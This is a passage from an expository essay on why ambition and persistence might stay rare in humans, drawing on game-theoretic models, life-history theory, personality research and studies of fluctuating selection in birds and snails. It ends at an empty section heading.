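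The war of attrition model doesn't fit many human pursuits. It describes two firms that lose money until one leaves the market, but not a mathematician working alone on a theorem, who has no opponent to outlast. People also settle many contests by rules such as seniority or ownership. Maynard Smith showed that if both contestants can see who arrived first, a rule that the first stays and the latecomer leaves is stable, even when arriving first has nothing to do with strength.

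### How a strategy could become a personality

In the war of attrition, waiting times must vary, but individuals need not have lasting differences. The same individual could wait briefly in one contest and for a long time in the next, as if drawing a number at random. Maynard Smith recognized that a stable population may contain individuals who differ for life, or individuals who all behave unpredictably in the same way, and his model gives no reason to prefer either. The contests between Siamese fighting fish that he cited as evidence fit both versions, since they varied greatly in length and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

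Explaining lasting differences requires further assumptions, such as that contestants value the prize differently and rivals can't see by how much. A very hungry animal should wait longer for food than a well-fed one. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) discuss models of this kind, in which each contestant can have a definite waiting time without randomizing. Persistence that comes from hunger changes with the next meal, but persistence that comes from a lasting condition, such as having no other way to gain status, may last as well. That would explain stable differences between people without requiring genes for persistence.

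A reputation for consistency can also be an advantage. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal might gain by being "maniacal" in a way that others recognize and cannot fake. They pointed to musth, a periodic state of aggression in male elephants, during which a dark fluid runs down the male's face and other elephants keep away from him. A person known never to give up could win in the same way, because rivals would not bother to compete. But if claims to be unstoppable were easy to make, others would copy them and rivals would learn to ignore them.

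A model of trust explains more exactly how observation can split a population into types. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) studies a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then cooperates or cheats. Each individual inherits a probability of cooperating, anywhere from 0 to 1, so individuals can randomize. The first player can also accept a slightly lower payoff to look at the other's past decisions.

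When players couldn't see each other's past decisions, cheating became the norm. When they could see at least two, the population often divided into complete cheats and players who were fairly trustworthy. Cheats did well against players who trusted everyone, while trustworthy players gained the trust of those who checked. This variety made checking worthwhile. Some simulations never settled down and kept cycling. The model is about honesty, but it shows that individuals who randomize can evolve into lasting types when others remember what they did. Applied to persistence, this would require people to keep track of who gives up, as they presumably do in small communities where everyone knows everyone.

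Hunt and Jaeggi also mention that flexibility takes time and can lead to mistakes, because a person has to judge each situation. Skills also favor consistent behavior, since someone who has spent ten years learning to lead has more reason to seek leadership again than someone who has never tried.

### Stubborn leaders and responsive followers

Leadership gives another reason for people to differ. In 2011, the zoologists Rufus Johnstone and Andrea Manica published a model in which leaders and followers evolve from a population of identical individuals. The biologist Franz Weissing explained it in *Nature* with the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but can't arrange where to meet. She prefers the opera and he prefers football. If they go to different places, both get nothing. If they meet, the one who prefers that place gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 1 − k, where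 k, between 0 and 1, measures how much they disagree.

The game is played over many rounds, and in each one a player either goes to their preferred event or copies what their partner did last time. The probability of sticking to one's own preference, λ, is inherited. If everyone has λ = 1, the couple never meet, and if everyone has λ = 0, they can keep swapping places forever. Selection first moves the population to an intermediate value, such as 0.5, and then splits it into leaders with a λ of perhaps 0.9 and followers with about 0.1. A leader and a follower coordinate best, because both soon end up where the leader wants to go. Neither type can take over, since leaders do badly when they meet other leaders.

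In pairs, however, leaders are the majority. Suppose, for simplicity, that leaders never copy, followers always do, and two of the same type never meet. If q is the share of leaders, a leader averages 1 − q and a follower q(1 − k). These are equal when q = 1/(2 − k), so with k = 0.5 two thirds of the population are leaders. The share rises with the amount of conflict, k, and never falls below half. In larger groups, a single leader typically emerges when there is little conflict and many do when there is a lot, according to *How leaders evolve* (2011), a press summary of the study. Leaders are therefore scarce in the model only in larger groups whose members mostly want the same thing.

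This model also treats leadership narrowly. Weissing pointed out that its leaders merely refuse to follow, whereas in African elephants the most socially responsive individuals are the likeliest to lead. He also noted that the model's players are equal in knowledge and power, and that real sticklebacks with conflicting preferences sometimes take turns. Still, stickleback experiments link leadership to persistence after failure. In *Initiative, Personality and Leadership in Pairs of Foraging Fish*, Nakayama, Harcourt and colleagues (2012) found that failing to get a partner to join a feeding trip affected shy fish but not bold ones.

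Human leaders may not benefit from leading. In two economic games described in *Selfish or servant leadership* (2010), leaders earned less on average than followers. Socially minded participants chose to lead more often than selfish ones, and people with dominant personalities were no more likely to lead than others. If leading usually left people worse off, leaders would be scarce, but it would be hard to explain why anyone led. Followers may reward leaders with esteem or later help, which a laboratory game played for money leaves out.

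### Overconfidence and the cost of conflict

Someone who tries for a position has to believe that success is possible. Johnson and Fowler modelled how accurate that belief should be in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009; final version in *Nature*, 2011). Two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it at no loss. If both do, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Individuals claim when they think they are stronger, but they misjudge the rival's strength by an amount ε, upward or downward with equal probability. They may also misjudge their own strength by a fixed amount k, where a positive k is overconfidence.

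A worked example shows why a false belief can help. Suppose a contestant and a rival are nearly equal, with ε larger than the difference between them, and the rival has an accurate self-image. Half the time, the rival overrates the contestant and makes no claim. A slightly weaker contestant who always claims therefore averages (r − c)/2, which is a gain whenever r exceeds c. A slightly stronger one who always claims averages r − c/2. With r = 3 and c = 2, the averages are 0.5 and 2. A contestant with an accurate self-image would claim only half the time, because of errors about the rival, and so would get half as much in each case.

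In this version of the model, everyone evolves to be overconfident when r/c is above 1.5. Between one third and 1.5, overconfidence and underconfidence can coexist, and below one third everyone may evolve to be underconfident. When Johnson and Fowler let the errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence evolved when r/c was above about 0.7 and underconfidence evolved when it was lower. Accurate self-assessment was stable only exactly at the threshold between the two.

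The hawk-dove example has a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 10, a ratio of 0.2. That is far below even the lower threshold of 0.45 that applies when winners escape most of the cost. So where losing a fight is very harmful, selection should produce people who underrate themselves and pass up contests they would have won. This could hold down average ambition without anyone punishing it. Johnson and Fowler also found that moderately overconfident individuals always beat both hawks, who in their terms are infinitely overconfident, and doves.

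However, Johnson and Fowler cite decades of psychological research in which most people overrate rather than underrate their own qualities, and they suggest that prizes in the human past were large compared with the losses from competing. If they are right, most people evolved to try for more than they would if they judged themselves accurately, which makes the rarity of strong drive more puzzling. Confidence probably gets people to enter a contest but does not keep them in it for thirty years. Johnson and Fowler's model includes only the decision to claim a prize. Many authors believe that overconfidence also increases ambition and persistence, but that belief was a reason for building the model, not one of its results.

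Johnson and Fowler assumed that rivals cannot see how confident someone is, so nobody can bluff. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) adds bluffing and models individuals competing with their neighbours in a network. Overconfidence and bluffing can then both spread, and highly capable individuals can be both overconfident and prone to bluffing.

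### Coalitions against upstarts

In all these models, contestants face each other alone or follow a leader willingly. People can also join forces against someone who has not yet harmed them. In 1993, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed that many small societies are equal because their members work to keep them so. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the rank and file together dominate anyone who tries to rise above them, whereas in a chimpanzee group a few strong males dominate the rest.

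Boehm drew on ethnographic accounts of 48 small-scale societies. Their members criticized, ridiculed and disobeyed overbearing leaders, deposed them or moved away from them, and in extreme cases killed them. Ridicule works partly because people want approval. The survey shows that such sanctions occur in many parts of the world, but it can't show how often, because it depends on what ethnographers happened to see or hear. They may know about an execution from two generations ago only through stories.

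The hawk-dove game shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that third parties impose an average penalty of K on every hawk in every contest. With the same prize and injury cost as before, the stable share of hawks falls from 20% to (1 − K)/5. A penalty of 0.5 halves it to 10%. A penalty of 1, which is half the value of the prize, removes all hawks except those that mutation keeps producing. The penalty stays the same as hawks become rare, unlike injuries from fights between hawks, so it can hold them at a very low frequency. But punishing a violent man is dangerous, and everyone would prefer that someone else did it. Weapons and planning reduce this problem, since five men who attack together by surprise run little risk.

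The primatologist Richard Wrangham turned this into a hypothesis about human evolution, set out at length in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He argues that once language allowed men to plan a killing in secret, perhaps 300,000 years ago or more, groups executed men who ruled by violence. Over thousands of generations, this selected against the tendency to lash out. Wrangham compares the result to domestication. Human faces became smaller and less heavily built, much as the faces of many animals did when people bred them for tameness.

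Even rare executions could have such an effect. Suppose each generation killed the most domineering 1% of men before they had children, and the heritability of domineering behaviour was 0.4. The average level of this behaviour would fall by about 0.005 standard deviations per generation, and by one standard deviation in roughly 190 generations, or a little over 5,000 years. However, if domineering men who escaped execution had more children than other men, even a modest advantage could cancel the decline. The 1% rate is only an illustration, because execution leaves few traces that archaeologists can distinguish from murder or war. The changes in the skull also have other possible explanations, such as women preferring gentler men.

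In their 2022 paper, *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki dispute the common view, largely shared by Boehm and Wrangham, that ancestral humans lived almost entirely in small, mobile and equal bands. That view relies heavily on evidence from foragers of the past two centuries, many of whom lived on land that farmers and herders did not want. Singh and Glowacki reviewed evidence from 34 regions and found many non-farming societies that were large, settled and politically unequal. They also argue, based on 27 archaeological sites, that some human societies may have been like this for more than 100,000 years.

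If so, coalitions would have selected against domineering men in some places, while selection favoured them in others. A chief who controlled a rich fishing site could reward supporters and survive attempts to bring him down, and his ambition might well have brought him more children. No one knows how many people lived in each kind of society. Subjects have also often killed their chiefs and kings, so the evidence does not show that unequal societies lacked coalitions against leaders.

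### Domination, effort and prestige

Even in egalitarian societies, people punished attempts to dominate others, and a person can be extremely driven without trying to dominate anyone. In 1969, the anthropologist Richard Lee described how !Kung foragers in the Kalahari belittle a large kill and tell the hunter that the animal is hardly worth carrying home. They do this to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief, but they still want the meat and want him to go hunting again.

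Wrangham's hypothesis is narrower still. In his account, executions selected against reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or insult, but carrying them out required proactive aggression, which is planned and calm. A man who lost his temper at every challenge was a likely victim, while one who spent years making allies and waited for the right moment might have organized the killing and gained from it. If anything, coalitions of this kind reward patience and self-control. They help explain why few people are openly domineering, but give little reason to expect persistence to be rare.

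Equality can still discourage effort indirectly. If a hunter has to share most of every carcass with the camp, an extra day's hunting adds little to what his own children eat, so he has less reason to work harder even if nobody objects. How much this matters depends on what else he gains from the extra work.

A man who hunts or heals unusually well often gains prestige, which people grant freely to those whose skill or generosity is useful to them, whereas dominance rests on fear. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that prestige evolved because learners gain by deferring to experts, who in return let them watch and copy. Hunt and Jaeggi point out that status differs even among nomadic foragers who share their food, and that it has many fitness benefits. Competence and a cooperative reputation bring support and attract partners. Foraging groups thus reward a man for exceptional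 skill but restrain him if he orders others about.

Drive brings more prestige than single-mindedness does, because prestige depends on others' goodwill. Someone who neglects friends, relatives and shared work for one private goal gives them little reason to help. Among the Tsimane, people who wanted to lead also tended to be warm and sociable. A forager who withdrew from camp life for years to perfect one skill would also have had nobody to feed him when he fell ill.

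## Short lives and competing demands

A person who gives nearly everything to one goal loses the goodwill of neighbours and has less time and energy for eating, resting, courting and looking after children. Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy among growth, survival, mating and parenting. In a life-history trade-off, a gain in one of these uses requires a loss in another. For example, a mating display can bring more mates but weaken the immune system (Del Giudice et al., 2015).

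Ambition directs time and energy towards status, which can attract mates and help feed children. Persistence keeps that effort going for longer. Because time is limited, whether more drive raises fitness depends on what the person gives up for it.

A small model shows why single-mindedness could be so much worse than ordinary drive. Suppose that fitness depends on status, health and child care, and that each rises with the square root of the share of time devoted to it:

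w = √s × √h × √c

The three terms multiply because high status adds no descendants if its holder dies young or all the children die. The best division is a third each. Someone who spends half their time on status and splits the rest evenly loses only 8% of the maximum fitness. At 80% the loss is 54%, and at 90% it is 75%. If status counts four times as heavily as each of the others, as it might for a man whose rank brings him several wives, the best share for status rises to two thirds, and spending 90% on it loses 45%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever each need is essential and effort on each has diminishing returns.

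### Benefits and costs of conscientiousness and extraversion

The psychologist Daniel Nettle applied this reasoning to personality in *The Evolution of Personality Variation in Humans and Other Animals* (Nettle, 2006). He argued that every level of a personality trait has benefits and drawbacks, so the best level depends on local circumstances. The table lists the benefits and drawbacks he gave for conscientiousness and extraversion. The blog post *The Evolution of Personality Differences* (2015) quotes the relevant passages at length.

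| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Work towards long-term plans; healthier habits and a longer life | Missed short-term gains, including mating opportunities; at the extreme, damaging routines and perfectionism |
| Extraversion | More sexual partners; more social support; more exploration | More accidents, hospital stays and arrests; children more likely to live with a step-parent |

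Nettle noted that patients with eating disorders or obsessive-compulsive personality disorder often have very high self-control and perfectionism. He accepted that some obsessional people achieve a great deal today but doubted that they would always have had the highest fitness in an unpredictable ancestral environment. In *The evolutionary fitness of personality traits in a small-scale subsistence society*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2014) describe the trade-off for conscientious people in much the same way, and add that evidence for such explanations in humans is sparse.

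Nettle tested extraversion more directly in *An evolutionary approach to the extraversion continuum* (2005), using an online questionnaire completed by 545 British adults averaging about 40 years old. Of the most extraverted quarter, 43.8% had had ten or more sexual partners, compared with 16.2% of the least extraverted quarter. People who had been in hospital for an illness or accident were slightly more extraverted, by 0.17 standard deviations. Extraversion had no reliable link with how many children people had or how much time parents said they spent with them.

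The study provides only weak evidence about ambition. Extraversion correlated with self-rated ambition at 0.31, so the two share about 10% of their variation. Nettle suspected that thrill-seeking caused the extra risk of injury, and a person can be ambitious without seeking thrills. He described the study as a way to generate hypotheses, which is fair for a sample made up largely of distance-learning students and viewers of a television documentary.

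### How the risk of death discounts distant goals

A distant prize is worth less to someone who may not live to collect it. If people die at a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = exp(−μt)

At a death rate of 1% a year, a person has an 82% chance of living to finish a 20-year project. At 3% the chance is 55%, so the reward must be 1.8 times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same on average. This applies to a project that yields nothing until the end. If the benefits arrive evenly over the 20 years, as when a hunter slowly improves, their expected value at 3% is 75% of what it would be with no risk of death.

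In 2007, the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compared death rates across hunter-gatherer and other small-scale societies. Among hunter-gatherers with little access to modern medicine, about 57% of children lived to 15, and 64% of those who did lived to 45. The second figure implies an average death rate of about 1.5% a year between those ages, when people would pursue most large goals. At that rate, 74% of people who started a 20-year project would live to finish it, so the prize would need to be only 1.35 times as large to make up for the risk of dying first. If a successful leader could expect twice as many surviving children as other men, that risk alone would not make the attempt a mistake.

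Raising a child also takes nearly 20 years, and people do it despite the same risk of dying before they finish, so mortality doesn't make them indifferent to the distant future. It mainly discourages goals that bring no benefit until they are complete, especially when the benefit would end with the person's death. Children can inherit a herd or a good fishing site, so a parent who dies partway through the work may not have wasted the effort.

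The formula also assumes that population size is stable. If a population grows at a rate r, children born earlier in a parent's life count for more because they start their own families sooner, and the discount becomes μ + r. If a new disease raises the death rate by two percentage points at every age and nothing else changes, growth falls by two points, so μ + r stays the same and selection favours no more haste than before. A higher death rate selects for impatience only if something offsets the extra deaths in a way that favours early births, for example if more infants survive because each gets more food.

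The anthropologist Alan Rogers derived a discount rate from kinship in a 1994 paper, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so a benefit to a child one generation from now should be worth half as much as the same benefit to the parent now. If a generation lasts 30 years, value that halves each generation declines by about 2.3% a year (ln 2/30). Rogers gave roughly 2% and predicted that young adults would be more impatient than their elders. At 2%, a prize 20 years away must be about 1.5 times as large as one available now to be worth the same. The economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes disputed his derivation in 2008, so the figure is better used as a rough guide to scale than as a measurement of human psychology.

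People also rarely know how dangerous their lives are. In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou worked out how to value a future reward when the hazard, the rate at which something might prevent its arrival, is itself uncertain. Suppose that low hazards are more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with an average of k. Averaging exp(−μt) over all the possible hazards gives a value of

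V(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Uncertainty about the hazard makes very distant goals more worthwhile. If the estimated hazard, k, is 3% a year but uncertain, a reward 20 years away keeps 62.5% of its value, compared with 55% when the hazard is known to be exactly 3%. At 60 years, it keeps 36%, compared with 17%. This is because most of the chance of surviving to collect a distant reward comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. Someone who has survived 20 years should lower their estimate of the hazard from 3% to about 1.9%, which gives them more reason to persist.

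### Caution in animals with much to lose

Maynard Smith and Price expected animals with many later chances to breed to be cautious. Biologists call this caution asset protection. In *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities* (2007), Max Wolf, Sander van Doorn, Olof Leimar and Franz Weissing used it to explain why some animals are bold in many situations and others cautious.

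Animals in the model live for two years and can reproduce at the end of each. Every animal inherits a tendency to explore its surroundings, ranging from superficially (x = 0) to thoroughly (x = 1). Thorough exploration leads to a better feeding site in the second year but uses up time needed for breeding in the first. The chance of breeding in the first year is (1 − x)^1.25, so even a little exploration reduces it noticeably. Each kind of site also becomes less productive as more animals use it.

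Selection splits this population into two extremes. Superficial explorers breed in both years at poor sites, while thorough explorers skip the first year and breed once at a good site. Neither type takes over, because its kind of site becomes crowded as the type becomes more common. In a population of stable size, each animal leaves one offspring on average (the basic model has no sexes). A superficial explorer therefore leaves about half an offspring per year, and a thorough explorer leaves one in the second year. A thorough explorer that dies between the two breeding seasons thus loses about twice as many expected offspring as a superficial one.

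Wolf and colleagues then let each animal meet a predator between the seasons. Acting boldly carries a 10% chance of death but adds 0.1 to the later offspring of an animal that survives. A superficial explorer can expect 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.54 offspring if it acts boldly, compared with 0.5 if it doesn't. A thorough explorer can expect 0.9 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.99 if it acts boldly, slightly less than the 1 it could otherwise expect. Boldness therefore raises fitness only in animals that expect less than about 0.9 future offspring.

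The same calculation applies to fights over resources. In the simulations, superficial explorers evolved to be both bold with predators and aggressive with rivals, and thorough explorers evolved to be neither, even though the two traits could have evolved separately. Wolf (2009) reprinted the full set-up in his doctoral thesis, including a version with sexual reproduction and five genes for each trait. That version produced a continuous range of personalities instead of two types, with an average correlation of 0.65 between boldness and aggressiveness.

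Applied loosely to people, the model predicts that people who have spent years investing in their future should avoid dangerous bids for power, and that people with poor prospects should be more willing to make them. This would help explain why few people combine long preparation with great risk. The model does not cover the many large goals that involve no physical danger.

In *Evolution of animal personalities* (2007), McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues objected that asset protection makes animals more alike over time. A bold animal that keeps winning has more to lose, so it should become cautious. In the predator example, four gains of 0.1 would raise a superficial explorer's prospects from 0.5 to 0.9, where boldness stops being an advantage. About two thirds of bold animals would survive that long. Lasting differences would require a very short life, or an early choice with such large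 effects that later gains hardly matter. McElreath and colleagues thought neither condition fitted stable personalities in long-lived animals such as humans.

Wolf and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* that an animal that immediately uses its gains to breed has no more to protect than before, so it can stay bold. Long-lived animals also choose repeatedly between building up for the future and using what they have, which can renew the differences between them. The researchers added that some individuals do switch, citing young people who take risks and become cautious once they have more to lose.

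The objection is strong for people, who can see their prospects change and have decades to respond. Asset protection alone explains ambition that fades after success better than ambition that lasts for life. Both sides agreed that positive feedback could make differences last, and Wolf's thesis describes several forms of it besides the rewards of practice. He cites a survey of several animal groups in which a previous win almost doubled the chance of winning the next contest, while a previous loss reduced it more than fivefold. Retraining for a new career is also expensive for people, so an early choice can keep someone on the same course for decades without any inherited persistence.

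### Whether bolder animals die sooner

The pace-of-life hypothesis predicts that animals which take more risks also grow faster, breed earlier and die younger than cautious members of the same species. If ambitious people were the human equivalent of these risk-takers, early death could be one reason they have not become more common.

*Paceless life* (Royauté, Berdal and colleagues, 2018) combined 179 estimates, from 42 articles, of how behaviour correlates with other parts of the predicted pattern. The study counted each correlation as positive if it agreed with the hypothesis and negative if it did not. The average was 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.14). A true correlation of 0.06 would account for less than 0.5% of the variation.

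| Group of estimates | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.14 |
| Invertebrates | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Vertebrates | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| Behaviour with growth rate | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.41 |
| Behaviour with lifespan | 0.14 | −0.06 to 0.34 |
| Genetic correlations | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |

The results varied greatly between studies, so the hypothesis may hold for some species and traits. The figure for vertebrates, which is the closest to the human case, is nearly zero.

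If bold behaviour is dangerous, bolder animals should die sooner, so survival is the most direct test. In *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020) reanalysed the original data from earlier studies, most of which had not separated an animal's usual behaviour from its behaviour on a particular day. The reanalysis gave 125 correlations from 24 species. On average, riskier animals did not die sooner; the correlation between risky behaviour and survival was 0.072 (interval −0.105 to 0.201). It was close to zero in the laboratory but 0.156 in the wild (interval 0.019 to 0.314), where bolder animals lived somewhat longer. Overall, behaviour accounted for about 4.4% of the differences in survival, but the direction of the effect varied between studies.

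Moiron and colleagues suggest that risk-takers may simply be in better condition. The biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong had explained in 1986 how such differences can hide a trade-off. A family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but families with expensive houses tend to own expensive cars because some families have much more money than others. Similarly, a strong animal can take risks and still stay healthy. The positive correlation in the wild therefore does not show that taking risks is safe for a given animal.

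Genes could produce the same pattern if variants that increase growth or fertility also shorten life, as the hypothesis assumes. Chang and colleagues (2024) combined the available estimates in *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs at the genetic level?* and found that genes associated with better survival also tended to be associated with higher values of other life-history traits. Mutation-selection balance predicts this result, because an animal with few harmful mutations should do better at many things at once.

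The link may also depend on living conditions. *Ecological conditions drive pace-of-life syndromes* (2018) reports that, in mosquitofish from two populations, the slower-living fish were bolder and more active on average, the opposite of the prediction. In *Evidence for Environment-Specific Pace-of-Life Syndromes*, Darmis and Guenther (2026) followed 344 female house mice throughout their lives, some on standard food and others on better food. They expected food quality to change how exploration relates to breeding and survival.

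These results do not support the idea that bold individuals are scarce because they die young, though animals must still divide limited time and energy among competing activities.

### The dispute over fast and slow people

Mice mature within weeks and rarely live for more than a couple of years, while elephants take many years to mature and live for decades. Biologists call this range among species the fast-slow continuum. Psychologists have applied a similar idea to people. A "fast" person is supposed to be impulsive, competitive and quick to start sexual relationships, and a "slow" person is supposed to plan ahead and invest in family.

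Figueredo, Vásquez and colleagues (2007) made one of the best-known attempts to measure life history speed in people. They built 20 scales from a survey of American adults, covering personal, family and social life, and extracted a single common factor that accounted for 70% of the reliable variation. They called it the K-factor and treated a high score as a sign of a slow life history. The result shows that people's survey answers tend to vary together, but not that high scorers mature later, have fewer children or live longer, which is what biologists mean by a slow life history.

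In 2020, Brendan Zietsch and Morgan Sidari published a critique of the whole approach. They mainly objected that a pattern across species need not appear among individuals of one species. Mice and elephants differ because selection acted on them separately for millions of years in different conditions, whereas people in the same town belong to one interbreeding population. The survey answers could also vary together without any evolved strategy behind them, either because healthy people with more resources can do well in many areas of life at once or because an upbringing that encourages planning may also encourage stable relationships.

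In *The evolution of life-history theory* (2019), Daniel Nettle and Willem Frankenhuis found that every recent paper they sampled from two psychology-centred groups used the fast-slow idea, compared with 4 of 30 papers from the other groups. In a 2020 paper, they argued that biologists and psychologists now run separate research programmes under the name "life-history theory". Biologists build mathematical models of how selection makes populations diverge, while psychologists mostly measure which traits go together in individuals and how those traits relate to childhood.

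Marco Del Giudice defends a revised form of the approach in *Rethinking the fast-slow continuum of individual differences* (2020). He accepts that the theory is incomplete and that applying it to individuals rather than species is difficult. He argues that similar principles may still operate within species and help explain why certain personality traits occur together, provided that researchers update their assumptions and methods. This is a reasonable case for further research, but in making it he gives up the claim that established biological theory already predicts fast and slow people.

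The scheme is also a poor guide to drive. It places competitiveness at the fast end and long-term planning at the slow end, so ambition and persistence should tend to occur in different people. But in the long-run study of Terman's gifted children, the more ambitious were also more conscientious. A negative correlation would have helped explain why strong drive is rare. Even a correlation of −0.2 would reduce the share of people more than two standard deviations above average in both traits from about one in 1,900, the figure if they were uncorrelated, to about one in 7,500.

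### What striving does to the body

Human studies have measured the physical effects of effort more directly. In 2015, the psychologist Gregory Miller and colleagues published a study of 292 African American teenagers in rural Georgia. They assessed the teenagers' self-control and family circumstances every year from age 17 to 20, and took blood samples at 22. They used the samples to estimate epigenetic age, which is based on chemical marks on DNA that change in a fairly regular way as people grow older. A person whose marks resemble those of someone older is said to be ageing faster.

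Among teenagers from poorer families, those with more self-control were later less depressed, less aggressive and less likely to use drugs, but their cells appeared to be ageing faster. In better-off families, self-control was associated with good results on both counts. Miller and colleagues called the resilience of the poorer group "skin-deep". Their findings suggest that the strain comes from sustained effort in difficult circumstances, where success takes more work and there is less help, rather than from self-control itself. The study could not show that self-control caused the difference, and faster epigenetic ageing at 22 does not mean that illness or early death will follow.

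Older research suggests the same. In 1983, the epidemiologist Sherman James and colleagues found higher blood pressure in Black men in North Carolina who had little education but strongly believed in overcoming obstacles through hard work. James named this style of coping after John Henry, a steel driver who, according to legend, beat a machine in a contest and then died of exhaustion. Later studies have had mixed results.

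In the general population, persistent people tend to live longer. Markus Jokela and colleagues pooled data on 76,150 adults in 2013 and found that the least conscientious third had about 1.4 times the death risk of the rest. Conscientious people smoke less and take fewer risks, which may outweigh any harm from hard work. These data mostly describe ordinary differences between people, so extreme effort could still be harmful. In 2015, Mika Kivimäki and colleagues combined studies of more than 500,000 workers and found that people working at least 55 hours a week had about a third more strokes than those working standard hours. People who work long hours may differ in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for several.

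Even if overwork causes strokes, most would come too late to affect fitness much. Based on Gurven and Kaplan's figures, only about 36% of hunter-gatherer newborns lived to 45, and by that age women had borne nearly all their children. Older people still helped feed and protect their grandchildren, so their deaths could reduce the number of descendants, but by less than a death at 20 would. Selection would act more strongly on what strivers gave up while they were young, such as a chance to marry or time to find food for a child.

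## Changing environments and the value of mixed strategies

The effect of a given level of drive on fitness can change with the environment, though most of the mechanisms so far assume it is constant. After a drought or a change of ruler, a temperament that helped the parents can harm the children. Selection might therefore favour driven people in some generations and easy-going people in others, so that neither kind replaces the other. It might also favour families whose members differ in drive, because relatives who all take the same risks can lose everything at once.

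### Selection that changes direction

Great tits are small woodland birds that differ in how quickly they explore new places. Fast explorers also tend to be bolder and more aggressive, while slow explorers adjust more readily to change. For *Fitness consequences of avian personalities in a fluctuating environment*, Dingemanse, Both and colleagues (2004) caught wild birds in a Dutch wood, put each one alone in a room with five artificial trees, and counted its flights and hops over two minutes. They released the birds and tracked their survival and breeding for three years.

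Beech trees produced a good crop of nuts in only one of the three winters. In the two poor winters, fast-exploring females and slow-exploring males tended to survive better, and in the rich winter the pattern reversed for both sexes. The researchers suggest that females, which rank below males, need aggression to get food when it is scarce. Males may need aggression more after a rich winter, because more birds survive to compete for territories in spring. Selection on a heritable personality trait can therefore change direction within a year. However, the study covers only one rich winter, with at most 78 birds of either sex in any year.

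Mouchet, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous selection on exploration behavior within and among West European populations*, repeated the test with more than 3,500 great tits from five populations, each followed for 4 to 18 years. Exploration had no effect on fitness when averaged over all places and years, but it did have an effect in particular places and years. This effect varied more with place than with year. Differences between populations accounted for 47% of the variation, differences between woodland plots within a population for 13%, and differences between years for 19%. Particular combinations of place and year accounted for the rest.

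Even so, the birds' exploration hardly differed from place to place. Place and year together explained only 4% of the variation among first-year birds. Mouchet and colleagues suspect that movement between populations and changes over time keep birds from adapting to local conditions. They leave open whether the varying selection maintains the genetic differences.

Selection can also differ between places that are close together. Nguyen and Johnson (2025), in *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations*, tested 1,312 wavy turban snails three times each. They measured exploration (how far a snail crawled in ten minutes) and how soon the snail emerged after a prod made it close its shell. They then released the snails on four reefs off southern California and estimated fitness from growth and survival over about six months. At White Point, each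 extra standard deviation of exploration reduced fitness by about 29% of the average. At nearby Bailey's Reef, exploration had almost no overall effect, but snails at both extremes had higher fitness than those in the middle.

Nguyen and Johnson expected slow-moving predators to make exploration more dangerous, but found only limited support for this. They also expected less variety where selection favoured intermediate snails more strongly, but found the opposite for exploration. The study compared reefs over one short period, so it provides evidence of variation between reefs but not over time.

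### Whether fluctuation preserves differences

In theory, even when each type does best in some years, one usually replaces the other. Turelli, Schemske and Bierzychudek (2001) credit the geneticist Everett Dempster with the first correct analysis, in 1955. Dempster considered organisms with one copy of each gene and showed that the type with the highest geometric mean fitness eventually replaces all others. The geometric mean over n generations is the nth root of the product of the fitness values. Suppose that good and bad years are equally common, and that a bold type leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as a shy type in good years and 0.6 times as many in bad ones. The bold type's arithmetic mean relative fitness is 1.05, but it eventually disappears because a good year and a bad year together multiply its numbers relative to the shy type by 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6).

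People carry two copies of most genes, so fluctuating conditions can preserve variants in more circumstances than if they carried one. J. B. S. Haldane and Suresh Jayakar showed in 1963 that a recessive variant can persist if the relative fitness of people with two copies has an arithmetic mean above 1 and a geometric mean below 1 across generations. The values 1.5 and 0.6 meet both conditions. While the variant is rare, few people have two copies, so its gains and losses are small and roughly additive, and it spreads. Once it is common, most people have two copies, so its gains and losses multiply and it declines.

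These conditions are narrow, and they apply to populations so large that chance plays no part. Hedrick (1974) found in *Genetic Variation in a Heterogeneous Environment* that in finite populations, fluctuating selection often preserves less variation than no selection at all. A swing in one direction can make a variant so rare that it disappears by chance before conditions swing back. Buerger and Gimelfarb (2002) modelled a trait that depends on several genes and whose best level keeps changing, in *Fluctuating environments and the role of mutation in maintaining quantitative genetic variation*. The changes did little to maintain variation unless mutation kept supplying new variants.

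Conscientiousness is so polygenic that fluctuating selection has only a tiny effect on any one variant. Suppose that selection on drive were as strong as selection on exploration at White Point but changed direction every generation. A variant that adds 0.009 standard deviations of drive would gain or lose about 0.26% each time. These changes nearly cancel, leaving roughly the square of 0.26%, or a few parts in a million, which is again too little to outweigh chance. Fluctuation may explain why no single level of boldness has the highest fitness everywhere, but it poorly explains why thousands of variants that affect drive persist.

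### Why steady growth wins

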